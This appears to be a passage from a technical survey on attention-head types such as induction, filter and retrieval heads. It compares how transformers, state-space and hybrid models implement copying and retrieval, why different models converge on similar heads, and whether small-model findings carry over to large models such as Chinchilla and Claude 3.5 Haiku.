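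A pretrained model's components are already chosen, so Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models of seven designs on the same task. Each sequence lists 32 key–value pairs, such as A 2 C 3 F 9, then repeats one of the keys, and the model has to give its value.

To see how a model solves this, they changed the relevant key in the list, which made the model fail. They then restored the original activation at the input to the second layer, at one position only. If restoring it at the value recovers the right answer, the first layer had already attached the key to the value, as a previous-token head would. If restoring it at the final key recovers the right answer, the first layer had solved the task by itself. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models.

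| Design | Intact | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based (short convolutions, then linear attention) | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena (long convolutions) | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The remaining designs, H3 and BaseConv, never got above 9%. Standard attention and Based store associations the way induction heads do, while Mamba and DeltaNet seem to retrieve the answer directly in a single layer.

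But studying a layer as a whole can hide two steps inside it. Arora and colleagues looked inside Mamba's layers and found that the short convolution had already moved information about the key before the model reached the final key. In nine of the ten models that learned the task to some degree, the convolution moved this information to the next key in the list, one position after the value. Arora and colleagues count this as induction, because association still comes before retrieval. Wang, Ge and colleagues found the same one-position delay in Mamba-130M. The two studies used different data and very different model sizes, so the delay probably comes from Mamba's design. Arora and colleagues did not look inside DeltaNet's layers in the same way.

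Mamba could not learn the list task without its convolution, but a convolution covering just two tokens was enough to restore this ability. On a second task, in which grammatical structure links keys to values that need not be adjacent, Mamba without convolutions still did well, scoring 93.4%. It attached the key to the value in one layer and retrieved the value in the next, as a transformer does. At least on some tasks, then, a model can learn the transformer's two-layer method when its usual shortcut is missing.

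How much the convolution matters depends on training. Boesch and Wee compared models with about 29,000 parameters and the same state size on recall of 32 pairs. Adding a short convolution raised accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98 in a gated version of DeltaNet and from 0.15 to 0.59 in Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. With a better learning rate, the gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 without the convolution, but Mamba-2 reached only 0.17. They cite *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) as evidence that tuning also recovers much of the original Mamba's recall. Whether a convolution is necessary is therefore unsettled.

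Boesch and Wee also found that whether the same design learns to retrieve can depend on the seed. In one test, the model had to recall one of four pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens. Only one seed in ten succeeded with ordinary training, compared with seven in ten when the stretch grew gradually during training. A two-layer attention model solved the task. Retraining a small transformer changes how many induction heads it has, but retraining these recurrent models can determine whether the ability appears.

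### Gathering and aggregating in larger models

Bick and colleagues studied pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, head L16H22, which they call a *gather head*, condenses each answer option into the option's final token. An *aggregate head*, L17H24, then attends from the end of the prompt to the summary of the correct option.

The model was cut down to its first 18 layers, with only the gather head and the aggregate head kept in the last two of those layers. It scored 66% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Without either head it scored about 25%, which is chance. The pair also helps the model look up keys in a list. In the full model, accuracy on lists of 20 pairs fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

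The same two steps appear in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. Restricting the relevant heads to gathering and aggregating did not lower its MMLU score, so these two operations are enough for the task. They occur in layers 35 and 36 of 64 (relative depths of 0.56 and 0.58, counting layers from zero), compared with 0.53 and 0.56 in Llama. Doubling Llama's layer numbers, as the feature matching suggests, gives the right location to within three layers. Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model, has its gather and aggregate heads in the same layers as Llama, but it is much weaker evidence because it was distilled from Llama-3.1-8B.

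Mamba models need more heads than transformers for the same operation, and their attention-like patterns are less sharp, spilling over onto neighbouring tokens. The cut-down Llama keeps 98% of its score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needs two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needs four to keep 86%. Disabling 20 such heads cut Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, but Llamba-8B's only from 60.7% to 59.0%. Counting heads would therefore make the models look more different than their operations are. Attention superposition causes the same problem within transformers.

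Bick and colleagues wrote that their results conflict with those of Arora and colleagues, which they attributed to the other study's shallow models and artificial tasks. Much of the conflict disappears because Mamba's one-layer retrieval contains two steps. The remaining difference is that Falcon-Mamba spreads these steps over two layers, while Mamba-130M does both in one. The tasks may explain this, since Mamba's convolution covers four tokens, which is enough to join A to B but too few to summarise a whole answer option.

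### Hybrid models

Many recent models have one standard attention layer for every few recurrent layers. In Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, Bick and colleagues found that the attention layers do the aggregating. Disabling nine attention heads in layers 47 and 59 lowered its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%. Zamba2 reuses the weights of two attention layers at several depths, and disabling a head at different depths had similar effects. Because a head in such a model has no single layer, it makes little sense to compare its depth with that of its counterpart in a transformer.

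Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, concluded that the recurrent layers of hybrid models contribute nothing to retrieval. When they switched off all attention in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini-1.6, accuracy at finding a sentence hidden in a long text fell to zero, and repeating the text and the question in the prompt did not help. This shows that retrieval in these models needs attention, but it may need the recurrent layers too.

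Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid models a list of eight key-value pairs and a question such as "What is the value of mango?" Removing the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5% or less in every model they studied, even with all the attention layers intact.

In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19 is the first attention layer to retrieve the answer, and the three recurrent layers just before it build its query. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the output of these three layers at the last token from the first run into the second. In 97–99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. When they recomputed the attention with a query formed without these layers, the head picked the right entry only about half the time. Forming the keys without them made almost no difference.

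In Qwen3.5, attention retrieves the answer, and the recurrent layers determine what attention searches for. A simple induction head has no direct counterpart to the recurrent layers' role, because its query comes from the current token. In this prompt, the last token is not "mango", so some part of the model has to carry "mango" to the end.

The recurrent layers can be swapped between models. Granite 4.0-H, from IBM, uses Mamba-2, while Qwen3.5 uses a gated form of DeltaNet. Zeng and colleagues removed the query-building layers from the 1B Granite model, which cut its accuracy to 1%. Inserting the corresponding layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, with linear maps to translate between the two models' representations, raised accuracy to 92%. A linear map alone gave 24%. The reverse swap also worked, as did putting layers from Qwen3.5-9B into the 7B Granite model. Putting Granite-7B's layers into Qwen3.5-9B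 recovered little accuracy, reaching 46% compared with 35% with nothing inserted and 75% for the intact model (measured up to layer 19).

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that any two designs share computation, because one model's layers can replace another's on new inputs. It covers only one artificial task, and the receiving model still uses its own attention layer for the lookup.

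Within the Qwen3.5 family, the first attention layer that these recurrent layers guide sits at a relative depth of 0.63 to 0.70 in all six models, from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. This is consistent with a fixed relative depth, but only every fourth layer is an attention layer, so few positions were possible. Query-building is more spread out in the larger models. Up to 9 billion parameters, one block of three recurrent layers is enough to redirect the answer. In the 27B and 35B models, several blocks each guide different attention layers, and no single block can redirect the answer. Searching a large hybrid for a single decisive block would therefore fail even though the model still performs the operation.

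### Behaviour, algorithm or parts

Copying appears in many models without standard attention, but unevenly, and purely recurrent models are still worse at it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives retrieval as a reason for hybrids to keep attention layers until a linear model can match a transformer of the same size, even on texts of about 4,000 tokens. It adds that accuracy alone cannot show whether linear models fail at storing information or at reading it back.

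Models without standard attention mostly lack the components that attention-based models use for copying. Mamba-130M, for example, has short convolutions with fixed weights instead of previous-token heads, and a state that blends all its contents instead of separate keys and values. A survey that looked only for the familiar heads would miss the convolution in its layer 17.

The two-step algorithm seems to recur, but this is less surprising in fixed-state models. When the second A arrives, a transformer can look back to the first A and then move one position along, as in pointer arithmetic. A fixed-state model cannot go back to the text, so it almost has to join A to B when it first reads them. Mamba therefore matches the transformer partly because Mamba has few alternatives. Models that have alternatives are more informative, such as the Mamba without convolutions that learned to spread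 induction over two layers.

A test of the reading step in Mamba-130M would strengthen the case. If the model matches the second A against the A stored in layer 17's state, editing only that stored A to encode another token C should make the model predict B after C and stop predicting it after A. Wang, Ge and colleagues changed A and measured only the loss of the original answer, which would also happen if the state stored A and B jointly in a form from which a different token could not retrieve B.

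## Why separately trained models would arrive at the same head types

Mamba-130M has no attention heads, yet it links a token A to the token B that follows it and retrieves B when A appears again, much as a transformer does. Something besides attention must therefore favour this algorithm, and the obvious candidate is repetition, which occurs in training text on any subject. Standard attention might then explain why transformers implement the algorithm with previous-token and induction heads. Some researchers also argue that all models converge on similar representations as they grow. These explanations lead to different predictions about which head types should recur, and there are good reasons to expect models to differ.

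### Repetition in the training data

Copying helps a model predict text only if tokens recur and the same token tends to follow them. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines a measure for each condition. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the sequence, and reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. If a ten-token sequence has four repeats and two of them are followed by the same token as before, frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5. A head that copied after every repeat would be right at two of the ten positions, using no information about the subject or the language. This would explain why the English and Chinese models that shared no training text both have induction heads.

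In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied the training data. They gave 12-layer transformers eight handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth character to label. Each character class kept its label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. If the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the model could also copy its label from there. To see which strategy a model had learned, they tested it on new characters with randomly assigned labels, where only copying works.

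Copying improved as more of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the ninth character's class had appeared three times earlier in the sequence, and as the number of classes rose from 100 to 12,800. It needed both conditions. Memorisation got worse as copying improved. The two coexisted only when some classes were much more common than others, with frequencies proportional to one over the class's rank, roughly as word frequencies are in natural languages. This is good evidence that language-like data favour copying, but Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for induction heads.

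Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did look inside. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten possible symbols. Each sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains, which are rules that give the probability of each next symbol from the current one. All the networks began by predicting each symbol according to how often it had appeared in the sequence. What they learned next depended on $K$:

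- Below about 94 chains, they learned to recognise the chain and recall its probabilities. The second attention layer spread its attention over the whole sequence and averaged information about neighbouring pairs into one vector. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the network predicted according to that other chain. They call this mechanism a task recognition head.
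- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, an induction head formed first, but memorisation replaced it if training went on long enough.
- Above about 7,000 chains, an estimate that Gibson and colleagues reached by extrapolation, the induction head should stay.

Both of the final solutions use previous-token attention in the first layer. Previous-token heads should therefore recur even where induction heads do not.

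Near the lower threshold, the seed decided the outcome. Of 64 networks trained with 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between circuits. Suppose the network blends the predictions of two circuits:

$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better. A circuit learns faster when its weight is higher, so an early lead grows even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. Two interventions support this account. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled the number of chains needed for an induction head to form. Giving the network each chain's identity, which speeds up memorisation, raised that number tenfold.

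If this holds for language models, a head type should appear in every seed when the data strongly favour it and vary by seed when two solutions are nearly tied. Induction heads seem to fit the first case. But ordinary text has no obvious counterpart to $K$, so the thresholds do not show how far real training data are from a tie.

### What attention makes easy

The data can explain why copying is worth learning, but not why transformers so often copy with the same pair of heads. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task that isolates this question. The context is a list of random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$, all from the same Gaussian distribution. The query $e$ and the target $v$ are

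$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\,e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

where $t_0$ is a hidden position, $C$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices, and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The model has to find the vector that correlates with the query and output the one after it. Every list is new, so there is nothing to memorise.

Gonon and colleagues trained transformers in the style of Llama 3 and GPT-2, with 2 to 32 layers. Models failed to converge in some settings, but every model that solved the task had strong previous-token and induction heads, which formed just as the error dropped sharply. The previous-token heads were always in an earlier layer than the induction heads. A recurrent network and three other designs without attention, all older than Mamba, did much worse at the same size, even with 30 times as many training steps.

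The circuit also worked on other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention layers of a trained model and trained only new input and output embeddings on a handwritten-character task. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the compute that training from scratch required.

This is strong evidence that transformers learn the standard circuit when a task requires matching and copying. It is weaker evidence about how models behave when other solutions exist, because Gonon and colleagues deliberately chose a task without shortcuts.

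They also studied why training finds the matching step. Their simplified model has a perfect previous-token head built in and trains only a matrix $W$, which scores how well each context vector matches the query. The correct match beats the vector at position $t$ by the margin

$$(e_{t_0} - e_t)^\top W e$$

One theorem shows that if training drives the error to zero and meets some technical conditions, $W$ keeps growing and its direction approaches the one with the widest margins. Attention then concentrates entirely on the correct position. In some of the training runs, though, $W$ had not reached that direction when training stopped. The theorem cannot explain why previous-token heads form, because the model starts with one.

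Gibson and colleagues' theory covers both heads, for data from Markov chains. In their reduced model, two numbers matter most. One, $\delta$, is the strength of previous-token attention in the first layer. The other, $\beta$, is how strongly the second layer matches the current symbol against what the first layer wrote. Each seems useless without the other, so one might expect training to stall with both at zero. But small correlations in the data push both of them upwards from the start:

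$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

Here $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. $F_1$ is positive because the symbol just before the current one is slightly more likely than usual to come next. This correlation has little to do with induction, but it pushes the first layer towards previous-token attention. When Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation by resampling the second-to-last symbol, $\delta$ grew, as the theory predicted, with the square of training time instead of linearly.

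On this account, different seeds arrive at the same circuit because training moves towards it from the start, without needing a chance fluctuation. The theory covers only two-layer networks, so it does not explain where the heads sit in a deep network.

### Convergence with scale

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers the more ambitious explanation that models converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they grow and learn more tasks, even if some learn from images and others from text. It suggests that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions, more strongly as they grow.

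Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours according to a vision model and according to a language model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was larger for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Bali and colleagues used to compare residual streams across seeds, gives higher scores to unrelated representations when the models are wider. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairings of images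 and captions to estimate the score expected by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The same correction would be a useful check on Bali and colleagues' comparison.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the local and global measures differ in more than scale, because nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and CKA does not. The paper instead connects all the items into one tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links that two models' trees share. This global measure also rose with model ability after correction. Agreement weakened, both locally and globally, when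 the distances also had to match.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in models of different modalities fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. In a small collection, two models may share neighbours because nothing closer is available. Agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable, but that result matters more for head types, because the question is whether language models resemble each other, and similar training text could make them alike without any convergence on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also suggests that some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations.

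Doshi and colleagues provide a version of the hypothesis that depends only on the data. Besides studying models trained on both of their artificial languages, they compared models trained on one language each. The middle layers of these separately trained models were still similar, and more so when the two languages shared more of their abstract rules.

None of these studies measured attention heads, which can differ even between models with similar representations. Greater capacity also doesn't necessarily push models towards induction. In a simplified version of Gibson and colleagues' memorising circuit, the number of chains at which memorisation stopped being worthwhile grew roughly exponentially with the size of the averaged vector. A larger network could therefore be more likely to replace its induction head with memorisation, unless its training data also became more diverse.

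### Reasons to expect variety

Chughtai and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on which parts of a solution recur, because they knew all the possible solutions in advance. They trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings $a$ and $b$, the network must output $ab$, the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both.

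The networks solve this with matrices. Each element $a$ gets a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The embeddings store the matrices, the MLP multiplies them, and the last step gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

which is highest when $c = ab$. For adding hours on a clock, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, where $\omega$ sets how far each hour rotates. Every group has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any set that tells all the elements apart, or several sets at once.

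All the networks used this algorithm, across seven groups, two architectures and four seeds for each combination. The representations they used varied. In 50 further runs on the group of reorderings of five objects, networks most often learned two: a one-dimensional one that records only whether a reordering is even or odd, and a four-dimensional one. Some learned a different four-dimensional representation or a five-dimensional one, and some learned more than two. None learned the six-dimensional one. The one-dimensional representation consistently came first, but the others had no strict order.

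The networks learned the usual four-dimensional representation more often than the alternative, although the alternative performs better for the same total size of weights. This counts against the idea that training always leads to a single optimum, at least in small networks.

Attention heads may follow a similar pattern, with each model learning some of a limited set of types. The analogy is loose, however, because the representations Chughtai and colleagues studied are interchangeable ways to solve one problem, whereas a successor head cannot replace an induction head.

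Models can also learn the same function without the usual head. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer of their transformers to attend uniformly, which rules out an induction head. The networks could still learn to predict chains they had never seen when the residual stream had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all the transition probabilities between ten symbols. They did so by averaging pairs of symbols, as in the memorising solution. Behaviour alone would not distinguish these networks from ones with induction heads.

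Redundancy is another source of variation in which heads fill a role. Tigges and colleagues saw heads in Pythia 160M lose their roles with no drop in the model's performance. If several heads can fill a role, training puts little pressure on any one head to keep it.

### Which types each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Should recur | Need not recur |
|---|---|---|
| Shared regularities in text | Induction heads, and successor heads wherever dates and numbered lists are common | Types that serve patterns found only in some data, such as heads that focus on locations |
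| Standard attention | Previous-token heads below induction heads, and attention sinks | Successor heads, since MLPs can also produce the next item |
| Convergence with scale | More of the types, including rare ones, in larger models, if convergence extends to heads | Rare types in small models |
| Many equivalent solutions | Broad functions such as copying | The number and position of heads, and specialised types |

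Data and architecture together explain previous-token and induction heads well, but successor heads less well. Gould and colleagues found no successor heads in GPT-2 Large, although its training text contained plenty of dates and numbers. One possible reason is that its MLPs increment such tokens instead.

Copy-suppression heads do not follow directly from any of the explanations. They correct the predictions of earlier layers, so they might recur wherever those layers copy too much. Whether they recur would then depend on whether the copying heads do.

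To help separate the effects of data from those of architecture, one could train the same transformer on versions of ordinary text with fewer and less reliable repeats, using several seeds for each version. If repetition in the text is why induction heads recur across models, they should form later or only in some seeds. Previous-token heads should be less affected, since Gibson and colleagues' memorising networks also needed them.

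## From small models to frontier models

Researchers have measured head types mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many of the models in daily use are far larger. Someone who reads that GPT-2 and Pythia have induction heads may want to conclude something about a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Existence: the large model has heads of the same type.
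2. Mechanism: those heads work in the same way.
3. Role: the model relies on them for the same things.
4. Coverage: the known types account for what matters in abilities that small models lack.
5. Methods: the tests that identify heads in small models still give the right answer in large ones.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a large model could have many induction heads but rely on them very little. The evidence is strongest for existence and weakest for coverage.

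### An early test on Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They chose multiple-choice questions because the smaller Chinchilla models fail at them. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, while the 70-billion version did so 68% of the time. They suspect that the ability appears only in larger models because such questions are rare in training text, not because the task is hard to learn.

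They started with the components that act directly on the answer. For a fixed scaling factor $r$, the final logits are a sum of what every head and MLP writes, so a single run gives every component's share. If $f$ is a component's output at the last token and $u_L$ is the unembedding vector for letter $L$, the component's direct effect on the right letter $X$ is

$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{r}\Big(u_X \cdot f \;-\; \frac14 \sum_{L \in \{A,B,C,D\}} u_L \cdot f\Big)$$

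In Chinchilla, 32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Lieberum and colleagues then ran the model on one question while copying in the outputs of these 45 components from a second question with a different correct answer letter. This recovered most of the model's performance on the second question. The questions came from six topics on which Chinchilla does especially well.

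The compute required had kept Olsson and colleagues from ablating heads in their larger models. It was less of an obstacle here because this calculation covers all heads at once and leaves only a few dozen components to patch.

The most interesting of the 32 were *correct-letter heads*, such as L40H62, which attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Their queries depend on an earlier head, L24H18, which attends from the last token to the text of the right answer.

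It was harder to establish what the correct-letter heads compute. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions, and they guessed that these dimensions encode "nth item in a list". Consistent with this guess, changing the separators between the options made no difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the whole model did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the particular letters A to D.

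In this test, the methods for finding heads worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, but the description of what the heads do held only for prompts similar to the ones it was based on.

### Induction in a production model

More recent evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024 without publishing its size. Kamath and colleagues explained individual attention scores by writing the residual stream at each position as a sum of learned sparse features. If $a_m$ are the features active at the current token and $b_n$ those at an earlier token, each scaled by how active it is, then

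$$q \cdot k \;\approx\; \sum_m \sum_n (W_Q a_m) \cdot (W_K b_n)$$

with further terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. The largest terms show which pairs of features make the head attend where it does.

The model completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and it contains both steps of the standard induction circuit. One group of heads attends from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and records at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copy it.

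The matching was more complex than in the textbook circuit. The heads in the first step attended to "Aunt" mainly because features for first names matched features for titles that precede names, though Kamath and colleagues did not analyze positional information. The heads in the second step gave weight to any name and extra weight to names of aunts and uncles. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", a match between "Mary" and "the token after Mary" contributed separately from the match on aunts.

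When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the others, so some heads had presumably been compensating. The two-step algorithm seems to carry over to Haiku, but the small circuits of 3 to 11 heads that Xu found in small models do not.

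Luger and colleagues found induction heads at all depths of the same model. The early ones mostly copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One responds to rhyme. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. It then promotes another line break, as a literal induction head would copy the token it attends to. Other heads match words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

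This supports the premises about existence and, in outline, mechanism. It gives weaker support to the premise about role, because helping to end a line of verse is a different use from repeating a phrase. Luger and colleagues also note that the usual induction score does not track the looser heads. A survey based on that score would therefore find Haiku's literal induction heads but miss many of the looser ones.

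Two large models can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. In Chinchilla, the information about which option is right seems to reach the correct-letter heads through their queries, and Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the keys stay the same whichever answer is correct. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found that information in the keys. A "correct answer" feature is active at the right option, and the query mostly signals that a multiple-choice answer is due. Moving the feature to another option changed the model's answer. The two teams used different methods, and the Haiku result comes from very few prompts, so the contrast is tentative. If it is real, finding heads that pick out the right option in a model is not enough to show how they do it.

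### Types that the small models did not supply

Chinchilla's correct-letter heads work roughly like the name movers in GPT-2 small, attending to one of several candidates and copying it. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger challenge to coverage. It studies how Llama-70B answers questions such as which item in a list is a fruit.

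Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the model on a prompt that asks for a fruit and saved the queries of certain heads at the last token. They inserted those queries into a run on a different list with a question about vehicles. The heads attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model chose it in 86% of cases. Patching one head at a time was usually too weak because other heads counteracted the change, so they trained a mask to select a group that works together. It selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. Blocking their attention cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while blocking random heads left it at 99.6%.

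The *filter heads* selected on object categories also worked for professions (84%), but less well for nationalities (50%) and hardly at all for rhymes (4%). Replacing them with the same number of function-vector heads, concept copiers or token-copying induction heads gave success rates of 8% or less. The comparison did not include retrieval heads, which also use a question to select part of the context, so some filter heads may be retrieval heads. It is also unclear whether smaller models have filter heads, because the experiments cover only Llama-70B and Gemma-27B.

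Llama-70B does not always rely on filter heads. If the question comes before the list, the model marks each matching item while reading and later retrieves the marked one. A researcher who tested only that order would conclude that filter heads hardly matter.

Haiku has other candidate head types. When asked whether a banana is yellow, it uses *concordance heads*, which attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two match, and *discordance heads*, which do so when they don't match. The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Amplifying the output of one of these heads could flip the answer between yes and no. Luger and colleagues describe another head that attends from a country to a city outside it. In 98% of 185 test sentences, each listing four of a country's own cities and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city. On ordinary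 text, though, many of the examples that activate this head do not fit the description.

*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) is much more optimistic, claiming that heads specialised for human-like cognitive functions recur across model families and scales. It identifies these heads by training classifiers on questions labelled by function. Such a classifier can pick out some heads for each label in almost any model, so finding them in many models is weak evidence that they do the same thing in each.

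Researchers found all of these types by choosing a behaviour or an unusual head and then explaining it. This method is good for finding new types but reveals little about how much of a large model the known types leave out.

### When removing heads stops working

Self-repair also seems stronger in some larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from several models and measured how much of each model's gain from repeated text disappeared. The loss was 63.7% in one model but only 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. The paper attributes the smaller losses to compensation. Part of the difference may come from removing a smaller share of the heads, since five heads are 3.5% of the total in GPT-2 Small and 0.7% in GPT-2 Large.

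Hybrid models show compensation more clearly. In Qwen3.5-9B, the attention layer that first retrieves the answer uses a query built by recurrent layers. When Zeng and colleagues removed those recurrent layers, the attention layer's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer. The equivalent removal in Qwen3.5-0.8B cut accuracy to 13%. Judged only by accuracy after removal, this kind of component would therefore look useless in the larger model.

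Swapping information between prompts avoids this problem because it changes what later layers receive instead of removing information they can compensate for. Swapping redirected nearly all of Qwen3.5-9B's answers. The filter-head and Chinchilla results also come mainly from swaps, which is a reason to prefer swaps at large scale.

Venkatesh argues that large models may be easier to study than people assume, because most deployed frontier models share keys and values between heads. Destroying 80% of a model's recall of simple facts took 50 to 135 removals in Pythia but one in each Qwen2.5 model, using facts that every model in the family knew. But in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, this is the same first-layer removal that ruins IOI, and finding a component that many abilities depend on is much easier than explaining any of those abilities.

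### New attention designs

Most current open-weight models differ from GPT-2 and Pythia in more than size. Some findings about attention heads have been tested under each of the main changes, usually in small models.

Mixture-of-experts layers leave attention unchanged, and Xu found induction and previous-token heads in OLMoE. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) adds evidence on retrieval heads from two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Few heads had high retrieval scores, and almost all of those were in the second half of the network.

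*Sparse attention* lets a head attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Developers can use head types to restrict only the heads that attend locally and spare the retrieval heads. The same study used one long text to make this split, after finding that retrieval scores hardly changed from document to document. But *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), which studied models that process images and text, found that only 71% of the text-retrieval heads identified at 128,000 tokens were also in the set identified at 8,000. A list of retrieval heads made with short texts would therefore be incomplete for long ones.

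DeepSeek-V3 uses *compressed attention*, also called multi-head latent attention. *Through the Bottleneck* found that the compressed vector preserves a token's identity much better than its position, which goes through a separate path. Induction could still work, since it matches on content, but the induction heads the paper reports are weak, with scores of 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.95 or more for the best previous-token heads. The paper suggests that sharing a compressed vector forces induction heads into a single layer. But every layer has such a vector, so sharing does not explain why only one has induction heads, and a second seed might have given a different result. The model it studied has 114 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, nearly 6,000 times as many.

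Linear attention and other recurrent layers change the most. In hybrid models, lookup still depends on standard attention heads, and Michalak and Abreu found that keeping just 15% of those heads preserved almost all retrieval ability. But *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compared how three hybrids look up items in the context, and in two of them, RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B, nearly half of the predictions fit none of the three mechanisms tested. Those two models are small, which may be part of the reason. The third, Qwen3.5 4B, behaved more like an ordinary transformer.

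### What post-training does to heads

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Most surveys of head types used models that had not had this additional training.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* tracked the heads that make a model follow a misleading hint at different stages of training. In three models, replacing the outputs of eight such heads with their outputs from a run without the hint reversed 69–92% of the answers the hint had changed. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, already had these heads, and most of these models followed hints in plain text. They seldom answered correctly in chat format, so comparisons in that format make it look as if assistant training created the behaviour.

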